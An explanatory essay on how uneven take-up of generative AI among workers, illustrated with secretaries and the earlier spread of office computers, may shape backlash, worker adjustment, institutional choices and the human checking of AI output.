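# How unequal adaptation speed across workers shapes the politics of AI deployment and oversight

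## What it means to adapt to AI at work, and how the speed is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images from written instructions. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, workers have adopted it at work at very uneven rates. They also differ in how well they use it and in what they could do if their job disappeared. Economists and political scientists study the effects of these differences. Some argue that people who fall behind turn against the technology, that their pressure leads to laws and union contracts, or that fewer people remain able to check what AI systems produce. All of this bears on deployment, meaning an employer's or public body's decision to use an AI system.

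"Adapting" can mean three easily confused things here. Take-up is whether and how often a worker uses a technology at work. Proficiency is how good the worker's results with it are, which improves with practice. The third meaning is moving to other work if the job disappears, which depends on adaptive capacity, or how well a worker could cope with losing the job given their savings, age, transferable skills and local openings. A slow adopter is someone who starts using a technology later than others in the same occupation, for whatever reason. The term describes only take-up, so a slow adopter may still become an excellent user or have enough savings to cope with losing the job.

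### Secretaries, fast and slow

*Computerization, Obsolescence, and the Length of Working Life* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2021) follows computer use in American workplaces from 1984 to 2017 and finds that secretaries and managers adopted computers at the same pace, which quickened once personal computers, word processors and spreadsheets arrived in the early 1980s. Secretaries also became good at using them. As managers began typing their own letters, secretaries learned to finish the electronic versions, send them out and keep electronic archives instead of filing cabinets. But as the software got easier to use, one secretary could serve more managers. Some secretaries moved into broader jobs as office assistants and office managers, but adopting computers quickly did not guarantee anyone a job.

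Workers in the same occupation look slow to move to other work. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) put general secretaries and administrative assistants at the 14th percentile of the American workforce for adaptive capacity. The occupation had 1.9 million jobs in 2024, and the government expects it to shrink by 2034.

Workers who adapt quickly to one tool may not adapt quickly to the next, either. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that clerical workers use generative AI less than the content of their work would predict. A short St. Louis Fed column on the same research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use it, against a predicted 61 percent. Yet the official task list for general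 secretaries, in O*NET OnLine's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*, includes "Learn to operate new office technologies." Bick and colleagues suspect that clerical workers are held back by modest technical skills and by privacy and compliance rules, which would slow willing and reluctant learners alike.

### Measuring take-up and proficiency

How quickly a group appears to adapt to AI depends first on what counts as use, so people can quote the same poll accurately to make AI at work sound marginal or normal. The polling firm Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 American workers in the fall of 2025. North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) reports that 12 percent used AI daily, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half used it at least a few times a year. By February 2026,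 according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, the share using it at least a few times a year had reached half, and the share using it daily or weekly had reached 28 percent.

Measuring the speed of adaptation means measuring change over time, and managers have adapted quickly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, shows that the share of managers using generative AI for work rose from 49.6 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 71.9 percent a year later. More than half of that rise came in the third quarter of 2025 alone. The survey behind the series added a block of questions on AI and work tasks that same quarter, so I would not read the whole jump as a change in behavior.

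That survey is the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues run online with about 5,000 American adults in each wave. Each worker types in a job title, and the software matches it to a detailed occupation and displays that occupation's ten most important tasks. The worker ticks the tasks that are part of the job, then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers who do the task that regularly use generative AI for it. In four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, adoption was above 20 percent in four out of five occupations, but above 70 percent in only one in six, and no task had adoption above 70 percent. So people who do nearly the same work differ a great deal in whether they use AI, and an occupation's average hides the slow adopters.

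Proficiency is harder to measure, and surveys mostly approach it through time saved. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about a third of people who used AI at work said it cut one or two hours from their tasks. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026) tracks the share of all work hours that office and administrative workers save by using AI. Both rely on workers' own estimates. Both also reflect the job as well as the user's skill, since a person who summarizes documents all day has more time to save than one who answers phones. Time saved is also weak evidence that the work was accurate.

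### Exposure, and how researchers score it

Researchers estimate where AI could matter before people use it by measuring exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scores that much later work relies on. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, classified the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. A task is E0 if a language model would save little time or lower the quality, E1 if the model alone could at least halve the time at equal quality, and E2 if that would take extra software built on top of the model. E1 tasks score 1, E2 tasks one half and E0 tasks 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with those O*NET marks as core counting double.

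To illustrate with three tasks from the secretaries' list, suppose raters put writing routine correspondence in E1, scheduling appointments in E2 and distributing the incoming mail in E0. If correspondence and scheduling are core tasks and mail is supplemental, the score is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5, or 0.6. Manning and Aguirre report a score of 59 percent for the whole occupation.

A score of 59 percent does not mean that 59 percent of secretaries, or any of them, will lose their jobs, because Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. Manning and Aguirre treat exposure as, at best, often a necessary condition for displacement, which means losing a job because the worker is no longer needed to do its tasks.

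The numbers also depend heavily on choices made in building the score, such as the half credit for E2 tasks, which is a convention. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recomputed how many Americans work in occupations scoring above 0.5 on the 2023 ratings. They got 5.5 million with no credit for software that nobody has built yet, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. They call the weight "a choice that no data can settle", and I think that is right, because it depends on how much an unbuilt product should count today.

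Exposure scores also depend on how tasks are averaged. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), weighting each task by the hours it takes raises the score for data entry keyers from 0.77 to 0.94. The choice of rater matters more. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric and produced average exposure estimates that differed 3.6-fold. They disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that combine mental and physical work. For *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), researchers simulated the tasks, and their results matched the rubric's well at moderate exposure but poorly at high exposure.

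The scores are a middling guide to who actually uses AI. Bick and colleagues could explain between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on which score they used. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined the 2023 ratings with records of what people do with Claude at work. According to the ratings, AI could speed up 90 percent of the tasks in office and administrative jobs. Actual use was well below the ratings in every broad group of occupations, though Claude already covered 67 percent of the work of data entry keyers. These usage figures are better read as minimums because they count only one company's product.

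### What human oversight means in an office

Anthropic lists human verification steps among the reasons AI use lags behind what the models can do. These steps make up most of the human oversight of AI in an ordinary workplace. A person checks what the system produced before it takes effect, and can correct or reject it. Oversight capacity is the skill, time and authority to do that.

Part of adapting to AI is checking its output, and secretaries have long done a version of this. Their official task list includes reviewing other people's work for spelling, grammar and company format, and recommending revisions. Suppose an AI system drafts the minutes of a meeting. Checking them takes more than proofreading, because the secretary has to know what the meeting decided. She also needs a quarter of an hour to read the draft, and enough standing to hold it back when her manager wants it sent. Without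 that time, she would be approving minutes that nobody has checked.

Eloundou and colleagues ran into the same issue when scoring tasks, because human raters and GPT-4 tended to get stuck on work where a rule or custom calls for human oversight or judgment. The researchers expected the need for supervision to slow the spread of AI at first, and users to learn over time when to trust its output. On that view, oversight is partly a proficiency that comes with use. But it also takes knowledge of the underlying work, and a worker can have plenty of that without ever having used the tool. Take-up figures are therefore a very poor measure of how well an office checks its AI.

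### Why an older worker may rationally learn less

Workers can be slow to adopt a new tool even when they are neither afraid of it nor unable to learn it. Learning takes time and effort now, while the benefits are spread over the years a worker has left, so someone near retirement has less reason to start. Hudomiet and Willis make this argument about computers and add that learning may take more effort with age, as a worker's skills drift further from those of younger colleagues. They allow an exception for people whose existing skills the new technology makes much more valuable, who might delay retirement to benefit. Economists have also tested the argument on retirement decisions.

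The arithmetic is simple. Learning pays if the yearly gains, discounted because money later is worth less than money now, add up to more than the cost. Call the first year's gain *g*, the interest rate *r*, the share of the skill's value that disappears each year *d*, and the years left at work *T*. If each gain arrives at the end of its year, the total is worth

*g* ÷ (*r* + *d*) × [1 − ((1 − *d*) ÷ (1 + *r*))^*T*]

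today. As an illustration with invented numbers, let learning cost 6,000, the gain be 1,500 a year and interest 5 percent.

| Value lost each year | Worth with 3 years left | Worth with 20 years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,085 | 18,693 |
| 10 percent | 3,703 | 9,542 |
| 30 percent | 3,016 | 4,284 |

If the skill keeps its value, a worker with 20 years left gains far more than the 6,000 it costs to learn, but a worker with three years left loses by learning it, because breaking even takes about five years. This is the usual horizon argument, and it predicts a gap between middle-aged and older workers in the same occupation. Hudomiet and Willis measure this gap as the difference in the share of each group using the technology, and call it the knowledge gap. The NBER summary *The IT Revolution and Labor Market Activity of Older Workers* uses secretaries in 1992 as an example. If 70 percent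 of those in their forties used word processors and 60 percent of the older ones did, the gap would be ten percentage points.

If the skill loses 30 percent of its value every year because the tools keep changing, neither worker recovers the 6,000 cost of learning it. The difference between what the two workers earn from it shrinks from about 14,600 to under 1,300, because a skill that fades this fast earns most of what it will ever earn in its first few years. Even someone with an endless career would earn no more than about 4,286 from it. With these numbers, learning stops being worth the cost for the worker with 20 years left once the yearly loss reaches roughly 20 percent.

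Workers may not adapt to AI the way they adapted to computers, partly because AI skills may become outdated faster. Older workers started using computers later but eventually caught up in most occupations, and a secretary who learned word processing in 1985 could expect to use much of it for years. If AI skills do become outdated quickly, age may explain less of who learns, and time may do less to close any gaps, because learning early would not help for long.

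This result depends on the example's assumptions about the cost of learning and the rate at which skills decay. At a cost of 3,500 instead of 6,000, the worker with 20 years left gains again and the one with three years left still loses, even with the 30 percent decay. At 2,000, both gain. The true cost may be low for many jobs, because generative AI takes instructions in plain language. Bick and colleagues have some relevant evidence on decay. Workers who use generative AI for one task tend to use it for others, which would fit a pattern where people learn it once, for a task where the benefit is obvious, and then apply what they learned to the rest of their work. If most of that learning survives a change of tools, the top row of the table is closer to the truth, and the earlier age gap should return.

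## Four views of what uneven adaptation leads to

Researchers hold four broad views of what happens when some workers adapt to a technology much faster than others. Some expect a backlash, meaning votes, protest or refusal directed at the technology, its makers, or the parties people blame for its effects. Some expect most workers to adjust. Others worry more about people losing the ability to check what machines do than about elections. And some argue that employers, unions and governments largely decide who falls behind. Much of this writing predates generative AI, and some of it deals with foreign trade or chemical plants, so applying it to an office with a chatbot takes some guesswork.

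### Backlash

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks it made sense for the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, to fight the machines, and that their reputation for opposing progress out of ignorance is unfair. In an Aviva Investors interview titled *The Technology Trap* (2019), he describes them as middle-income craftsmen who lost their work to children in factories. Cheaper cloth came nowhere near making up for their lost income. *The Technology Trap* (Frey, 2019), his book of the same name, describes the whole Industrial Revolution as making society far richer in the long run but devastating large parts of the population in the meantime.

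In the modern version of the argument, the political effect depends on how governments respond to people's losses. Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2024), in *A Popular Backlash Against Globalization?*, describe a bargain in which Western democracies opened their markets to trade after the Second World War and used the welfare state to spread the gains. The bargain began to fail in the 1990s. Growth slowed as competition from China picked up, and countries undercut one another's corporate taxes, which left less money to compensate the losers. Unemployment benefits also could not replace a region's main industry. Many voters concluded that the mainstream parties did not understand their problems and turned to parties that presented themselves as an alternative. The argument is mainly about trade, but Colantone and colleagues count automation among the shocks that work in a similar way. Colantone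 and Stanig (2019), in *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe*, called the failure to deal with such losses a key factor in the rise of radical-right parties.

Workers can lose status without losing income. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) studies routine workers, who follow set procedures in factories and offices. Many keep their jobs until they retire but watch other people pull ahead. Kurer argues that their fear of losing social status drives support for right-wing populist parties, whereas people who lose their jobs tend to make economic demands. Kurer and van Staalduinen use "status discordance" to mean the gap between the status people expected as children and the status they reached. A clerk who earns as much as her mother did in the same job could feel it if she grew up expecting to do better.

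If this is right, the anger should come largely from people in the middle who still have work, and benefit payments may not calm it. The anger should also lag behind the technology. Free Systems' newsletter post *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts this lag for AI and says the real political backlash has not started. The post cites a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that within five years AI could eliminate half of all junior office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

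The argument explains backlash among slow adopters, though, only if we also assume that they lose pay, status or jobs because they are slow. The Luddites suffered because the factories no longer needed their skill, not because they were slow to learn the new machines. Kurer, and Colantone and colleagues, likewise write about people whose occupations or regions decline, however quickly those people picked up new tools.

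### Adjustment

The political scientists Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer think that people who predict a large backlash have paid too little attention to the winners. In *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2022), they point to "ordinary winners", the many workers who gain modestly from a new technology, as distinct from a small elite of successful founders. Someone whose pay rises a little each year as her industry buys better software has little reason to revolt and may even reward the party in office.

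There is an economic reason to expect many such people. Gallego and Kurer describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which automation limits itself: when firms automate a great deal, labor gets cheaper, so they have less reason to automate further and more reason to create new tasks for people. But employment can fall if a technology makes it easier to automate old tasks without making it equally easy to create new ones, an exception that matters for AI.

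Some workers will lose their jobs even if total employment holds up, so the case that workers will adjust also depends on how those workers cope. Manning and Aguirre argue that highly exposed workers often have the means to manage a move, with clerical workers the main exception. Workers with savings can search longer instead of taking the first offer. Those in large local labor markets are more likely to be able to stay in their occupation, where their experience still counts. Workers who keep their jobs have to learn to use AI, as most older workers eventually did with office computers. If all of this holds, only a minority will lose out, and Gallego and Kurer conclude that a large backlash is not inevitable.

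However, the numbers of winners and losers may be a poor guide to their political influence. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make choices, holds that losses affect people more strongly than equal gains. Gallego and Kurer mention it as a possible reason why researchers have neglected winners, but it also makes a large number of winners less reassuring. Two people who feel cheated may affect an election more than ten whose pay has risen slightly.

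The estimates of how well workers cope are also limited. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) note that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs that left related occupations stable. A payroll clerk who loses her job today can apply to be a bookkeeper. If AI cuts bookkeeping jobs at the same time, she competes with laid-off bookkeepers, and her transferable skills help much less.

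AI may also benefit different people than computers and robots did. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that people see AI's gains and losses as distributed differently from those of earlier automation, which mainly displaced labor. Gallego and Kurer say that the group of losers has been fairly small so far, but that AI could enlarge it.

### Oversight erosion

The classic argument about oversight comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a plant because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

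Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who has spent years watching the controller may handle the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and then correcting. He has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. His knowledge of the plant also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute.

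The operator also has to know what the plant is doing right now. People who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has not had that time.

Watching is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but operators can write down numbers without taking them in.

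Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking the operator to check the computer's decisions, which she called "an impossible task." The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. It also weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, and if the company did not trust human judgment in the first place, it is unclear why the operator's should be final.

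The problem may stay hidden for a generation. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that they were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. She thought the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because they fail so rarely that operators get no practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in each shift or, if managers dismissed the idea, giving them a simulator. Where a person must check individual decisions, she wanted the computer to use methods a person can follow, even if they are less efficient.

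The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an article from July 2026, applies this reasoning to AI with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system. Eventually she may no longer sense when a clause was left out on purpose. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The article also describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking because the machine is usually right. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a law can give a reviewer the power to step in without ensuring that she can tell when she should. The article's test is whether the reviewer could still do the job without the AI.

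That test seems too strict for some office work. A secretary can check drafted minutes against her own notes even if she could no longer write them as well herself. Bainbridge's argument also depends partly on speed. A plant or an aircraft may leave operators only seconds to react, and she granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A lawyer can spend an afternoon on a contract, so Bainbridge's point about fading skill applies to offices more clearly than her point about decisions too fast to check. But a lawyer with forty contracts to read that afternoon could be under time pressure too.

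People who hold this view expect the harm to appear as errors that nobody catches, and to grow as the systems improve. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* extends Bainbridge's concerns to AI agents that do office work while a person watches. In this view, the workers most at risk are the enthusiastic early adopters and the recruits who never learn to do the work by hand.

### Institutions decide

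People who think institutions matter most attribute much of the apparent difference between workers to how others have treated them. Employers choose who gets a license, who gets paid time to learn and whose work the software takes over, though unions and laws can limit those choices. A secretary whose employer blocks AI tools over privacy will look slow to adapt in a survey, even if she wants to use them. Bick and colleagues suspected that such rules were part of the reason clerical workers use AI so little.

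The same people argue that the technology itself is partly a choice. Frey separates technologies that make workers more productive from technologies that replace them. A London School of Economics review of his book quotes him as saying that whether workers lose out depends on "the societal distribution of political power." Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more broadly in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that new technology brings shared prosperity only when enough people have the power to steer it that way. Gallego and Kurer accept much of this. Their review takes technology as given, but they call this a "wild simplification" because politics as well as economics directs innovation.

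An optimistic view aimed at policymakers comes from the American think tank SCSP. Its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) argues that AI can mostly assist workers instead of displacing them, provided that firms, governments and educators act soon. This implies that two firms with similar staff and the same software should end up with different gaps between workers if only one of them trains everybody. The gap should also shrink soon after an employer changes its rules, rather than only after a generation of workers retires.

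After the fact, one can trace almost any outcome to somebody's decision, so this argument is testable only when its supporters say in advance which decisions matter and how much difference they should make. Giving workers a say does not necessarily help those who adapt slowly. Gallego and Kurer suggest that unions may protect the wages of existing routine workers but limit the creation of new jobs.

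### Where the views fit together

Suppose an employer buys an AI payroll system and trains only the supervisors to use it. Within a year, eight of the twelve clerks teach themselves the system and move to slightly better-paid work answering employees' questions. Two retire, and the employer doesn't replace them. The last two keep their jobs but now take instructions from people they once trained, and they start voting for a party that promises to throw out all the incumbent politicians. Five years later the system misapplies a tax rule, and nobody notices because nobody in the office has calculated a paycheck by hand for years. This office could fairly serve as an example for all four views.

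Most workers can adjust, in the sense of having a job and a decent wage, while some of them turn against the people in charge. Manning and colleagues say that their index covers finding new work and earning a living, but not the loss of meaning and identity that can come with losing a job. By that measure, Kurer's anxious voters would often count as having adjusted.

Status also matters in Bainbridge's plants. She observed that operators whose work had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last sign of their standing. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This small act of resistance may also have maintained their skills.

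Adjustment and oversight conflict more directly. If all workers catch up and use the tool for everything, the gap between them disappears, but no one still practices the work without it.

### Where they part

The case for adjustment depends on the gap between fast and slow adapters closing, so the first question is whether it does. Late starters may come to use AI as often as early adopters but use it badly, which would close the gap in use but not in skill. The gap can also close because the slowest workers have left work. In a survey of people still employed, this would look like catching up, but Frey would count those who left among the casualties. If AI skills become outdated quickly, a new gap may open before the old one closes.

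Even if slow adopters lose their jobs more often, slowness may not be the cause. If it is, teaching them the tool would protect them, but training won't help if employers are cutting the whole occupation, as happened to many secretaries who had mastered word processing. People who expect a backlash can accept either explanation, because their prediction depends only on workers suffering a loss. Those who stress institutions would look for a third possibility, that an employer trains only the people it already plans to keep. In that case, the employer's plan causes both the slowness and the job loss.

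Blame matters because anger at migrants or trade puts no pressure on AI companies. Gallego and Kurer give three reasons to expect misplaced blame. Foreigners are easier to resent than a machine, particularly a machine that does one's own work. Parties already have slogans about borders and tariffs. Technology usually changes jobs gradually, without a single event to point to. Colantone and colleagues agree that voters need not identify the true cause, and think they can still vote in anger against whoever is in charge.

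AI may be easier to blame than earlier office software because it spread quickly and a few well-known companies make it. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says that many Americans, judging by the last 20 years of technology, are not convinced they will be among the winners. People who think that way already link their prospects to technology, which may make them quicker to blame AI.

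Even correctly aimed anger may change nothing. In Frey's history, craft guilds before the Industrial Revolution had enough influence that monarchs often blocked machines that threatened guild members. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's government sided with the manufacturers, and the rioters lost. The outcome depended on whom the government backed, which supports the view that puts institutions first. Workers also have to decide what to ask for. A party can promise a tariff in one sentence, but the usual remedy for technological change is continuous retraining, and Gallego and Kurer point out that workers may find it costly and unappealing.

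The last question is whether slow or fast adopters make better overseers. Bainbridge's reasoning favors slow adopters, because they still do the work and would recognize a bad result. But someone who has never used an AI system does not know how it tends to go wrong, and Eloundou and colleagues expected users to learn with experience when to trust it. The best checker may be a person who did the job by hand for years and then took up the tool, much like the operators Bainbridge described in 1983. If so, the quality of oversight also depends on whether people learn the job before the tool, and employers control that order.

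## What slow adoption of office computers cost, and whether the gap closed

Office computers are the best check on whether late adopters catch up, because American surveys began tracking who used them at work in 1984 and the workers who were slow then have since ended their careers. Using three decades of those surveys, Hudomiet and Willis estimated that older workers who fell behind younger colleagues in the same job retired earlier and earned less. They also found that the difference in computer use between age groups had disappeared by the mid-2010s. By then, however, nearly everyone who had been behind in the 1980s had retired, so the closed gap is weak evidence that they caught up.

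### How the study measured falling behind

Most of the evidence comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey of about 60,000 households. Interviewers question each household for four months in a row, then again in the same four months a year later, so researchers can see whether someone who had a job one March still had one the next. Hudomiet and Willis linked more than seven million such pairs of interviews. They took computer use from extra questions included 14 times between 1984 and 2017, and pay from the survey's yearly income questions. For retirement plans they used the Health and Retirement Study, which repeatedly interviews the same Americans over 50.

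They then sorted workers into 24,448 groups by occupation, education, race, gender and age, and estimated the knowledge gap for each group in each year. The calculation uses workers in their forties as the yardstick for how useful computers are in a job:

gap = share of workers for whom computers are useful × share of those workers who don't know how to use them

In the earlier secretary example, 70 percent of the middle-aged women and 60 percent of the older women used word processors. Seventy percent of the older women needed one, but one in seven of those couldn't use it, which accounts for the ten-point gap.

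The measure works only if workers use a computer whenever it is useful and they know how, everyone under 50 learns to use one when it is useful, and computers are as useful to a secretary of 60 as to one of 45. Hudomiet and Willis concede that the second assumption is probably too strong, and that without it the gap is just a difference in use. The third could fail too. If a manager gave the new machines to the younger secretaries and left the filing to the older ones, the measure would wrongly attribute the older women's lower use to a lack of computer skills.

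The estimates rely on computers having reached different occupations at different times. Comparing jobs with many computers to jobs with few would also capture other differences between those jobs, such as those between accountants and cleaners, so the first model follows the same group over time. It tests whether older secretaries, for example, left work at a higher rate than usual in years when their gap was wider than usual, after removing changes that affected all older workers that year. The second, stricter model compares older workers with colleagues in their forties in the same group and year, which removes the effect of a slump in demand that hit all secretaries equally.

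### What a ten-point gap cost

The gap peaked in the late 1980s and early 1990s among highly skilled workers, and later and at a lower level among the less skilled. There was never a gap among computer programmers, who all used computers even in the 1980s. Older property managers, salespeople and foremen still lagged in the late 2000s.

According to NBER, the gap raised the share of workers aged 50 to 69 who retired each year from about 8 percent to over 9 percent. This is based on an estimate that a ten-point gap added 1 to 1.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of leaving the labor force, meaning neither working nor looking for work. A ten-point gap also cut annual pay by 2.5 to 7 percent. The higher figure includes people who worked fewer weeks. The lower one comes from a stricter model applied to people who worked all year, so it is closer to the effect on the rate of pay. The share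 of older workers moving from full-time to part-time jobs each year also rose by about 0.6 percentage points.

Hudomiet and Willis found no rise in unemployment, the figure that politicians and newspapers watch most closely, because the additional people who left work stopped looking for jobs. The gap also had no detectable effect on depression or job enjoyment, although the sample for those questions was much smaller.

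A group average can hide large losses for a few people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 secretaries over 50 need a word processor and cannot use one. In an ordinary year, about 80 of the 1,000 would leave the labor force, and the gap adds another 10 to 14. If all the extra leavers come from the 100, their yearly chance of leaving rises from 8 percent to between 18 and 22 percent. The study cannot confirm that they do, since some of the extra leavers may have learned the new software and disliked it.

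In the Health and Retirement Study, workers aged 55 to 59 with a ten-point gap went on to work about 0.8 fewer years by around age 65. By the same reasoning, if only the people who lacked the skill were affected, each would have lost 7.8 years, but the average person in the sample worked only 7.3 years over the period. Either the effect also reached people who could use computers, or the estimate is too high. The estimate comes from about 6,000 people and has a wide margin of error, so the larger survey is the better guide to the size of the effect.

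The costs fell unevenly. This table shows the stricter model's estimates for a ten-point gap, by group:

| Group | Added yearly chance of leaving the labor force | Change in annual pay, full-year workers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.8 points | −5.7% |
| Men | 0.7 points | none detectable |
| Office and administrative workers | 2.4 points | −6.2% |
| Managers | 1.7 points | −1.7% |
| Professionals | 1.3 points | −1.9% |
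| Aged 60 to 64 | 1.7 points | none detectable |
| Aged 65 to 69 | 1.0 point | −4.1% |

Secretaries belonged to the two groups with the largest losses, women and office workers. Hudomiet and Willis suggest that women were less likely than men to learn to use computers, and that office workers had less freedom than professionals to avoid using them. They also mention that computers eliminated some office jobs, which learning the software would not have prevented. The effect on departures was smaller after 65, perhaps because people still working at that age are not typical.

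### Whether slowness caused the early retirements

Causation could also run the other way, with plans to retire leading workers not to learn computers. A secretary who has decided to retire in two years has little reason to learn a new program. Friedberg (2003), in *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, found that nearness to retirement, more than age itself, explained why older workers used computers less than prime-age workers. Computer users also retired later than non-users. Some of them may have learned because they already planned long careers, but the analysis suggested that using a computer also led people to postpone retirement.

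Neither of Hudomiet and Willis's models fully removes this problem. Suppose an employer offered its older clerks a generous early pension in the same years that it bought computers. Those clerks would skip the training and leave early, and comparing them with colleagues in their forties would make it look as though the gap had caused them to leave. Hudomiet and Willis know of no economic reason why such coincidences would line up across occupations, but they grant that it is possible. The pay results help a little. People who worked all year in jobs with a wide gap earned less while they were still there, which fits skills losing value better than it fits a retirement planned for other reasons. However, someone already planning to retire might also earn less because they passed up a promotion.

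Other researchers favor selection as the explanation. *Extended Working Lives in Denmark and Finland* (Komp-Leukkunen, 2024) reports that an earlier study by Schleife found no significant effect of computer use on older people's employment after accounting for differences between workers and between companies. Another study in the same review found that training helped keep older workers in their jobs in the late 1990s, but not enough to offset the effect of computers in pushing them out. The evidence as a whole supports some real effect of falling behind, but the size of that effect is less certain than a narrow range like 1 to 1.4 points suggests.

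Bartel and Sicherman (1999), in *Technological Change and the Labor Market*, studied older American men between 1966 and 1983, using productivity growth in each man's industry as a proxy for technological change. Men in industries that changed quickly year after year retired later than men in slower ones, but when change sped up unexpectedly, men retired earlier, especially those aged 65 and over.

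Training explains how these findings fit together. In an industry where equipment always changes, workers may train throughout their careers, and they stay in their jobs longer to benefit from it. An unexpected jump in the pace of change makes existing skills lose value faster, and older workers are unlikely to retrain to make up the difference. The pace of change therefore seems to matter less than whether workers and employers had prepared for it. However, productivity growth is a rough proxy for the tools workers use, and a study of men provides little evidence about the women who lost most from office computers.

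The same researchers found that employers can prepare people for change. Between 1987 and 1992, young production workers in faster-changing manufacturing industries were more likely to get formal company training, and the training gap between more and less educated workers was narrower in those industries. Older clerical workers may have received less training. NBER suggests that companies may have thought it wasn't worth retraining people so close to the end of their careers. If so, the age gap partly reflects how little employers spent on retraining older staff.

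### Learning, leaving and replacement

Older workers seem to have fallen behind in using computers for a while and then caught up. Belbase and Chen (2019), in *How did computerization since the 1980s affect older workers?*, report that 49 percent of workers aged 55 to 64 used computers in the late 1990s, against 61 percent of those aged 25 to 54. By 2012 the shares were 86 and 88 percent. The two groups also moved out of routine jobs, the kind that computers could most easily take over, at a broadly similar pace. Belbase and Chen conclude that older workers fared just like everyone else.

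But these figures compare age brackets, and the people in a bracket change. Someone who was 55 in 1998 was 69 by 2012, so no one in the older group at the start was still in it at the end. The older workers who had caught up by 2012 had been in their forties in 1998, when many of them already used computers. They were also better educated. The share of workers aged 55 to 64 with a college degree rose from 11.5 percent in 1979 to 31.8 percent in 2017, which Belbase and Chen give as one reason for the convergence. They also say that their figures describe broad trends and do not follow individuals.

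The mid-2010s finding in Hudomiet and Willis has the same limit. Workers who were between 50 and 69 in 1984 were over 80 by 2015, so the gap's disappearance cannot show that they learned to use computers. The survey also had no questions about computer use at work after 2003, so the evidence of later convergence comes from internet use at work and from computer and internet use at home. All the figures for use at work leave out people who had already stopped working.

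The gap could close because older workers learned, because those who hadn't learned left, or because younger workers who already knew how to use computers turned 50. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 older secretaries use word processors, or 60 percent, compared with 70 percent of younger secretaries. Suppose that nobody learns or joins, and that 8 percent of the older secretaries leave each year, except for the 100 who lack the skill, who leave at 20 percent. After five years, the share using word processors rises to about 63 percent, which narrows the gap from ten points to seven. These departures alone could not close the gap, because even if all 100 left at once, 600 of the remaining 900 would use word processors, or 67 percent, still three points below the younger secretaries.

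Learning or replacement must therefore account for most of the change. Younger people certainly learned. Hudomiet and Willis estimate that among workers who started their careers in the 1980s, the share using a computer at home rose from about 30 percent after ten years of work to about 70 percent ten years later. Few people stop working in their thirties and forties, so departures can't explain a rise that large. The evidence of learning is much thinner for people who were already 55 when word processors arrived.

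Average pay can mislead in the same way. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, linked US tax records of earnings to the text of important patents. They counted a patent as labor-saving for an occupation if it resembled the occupation's routine tasks, and as labor-augmenting (helping people do the job) if it resembled the non-routine tasks. A system for estimating construction costs, for instance, counts as labor-augmenting for architects. The researchers compared workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to such patents with workers at the median.

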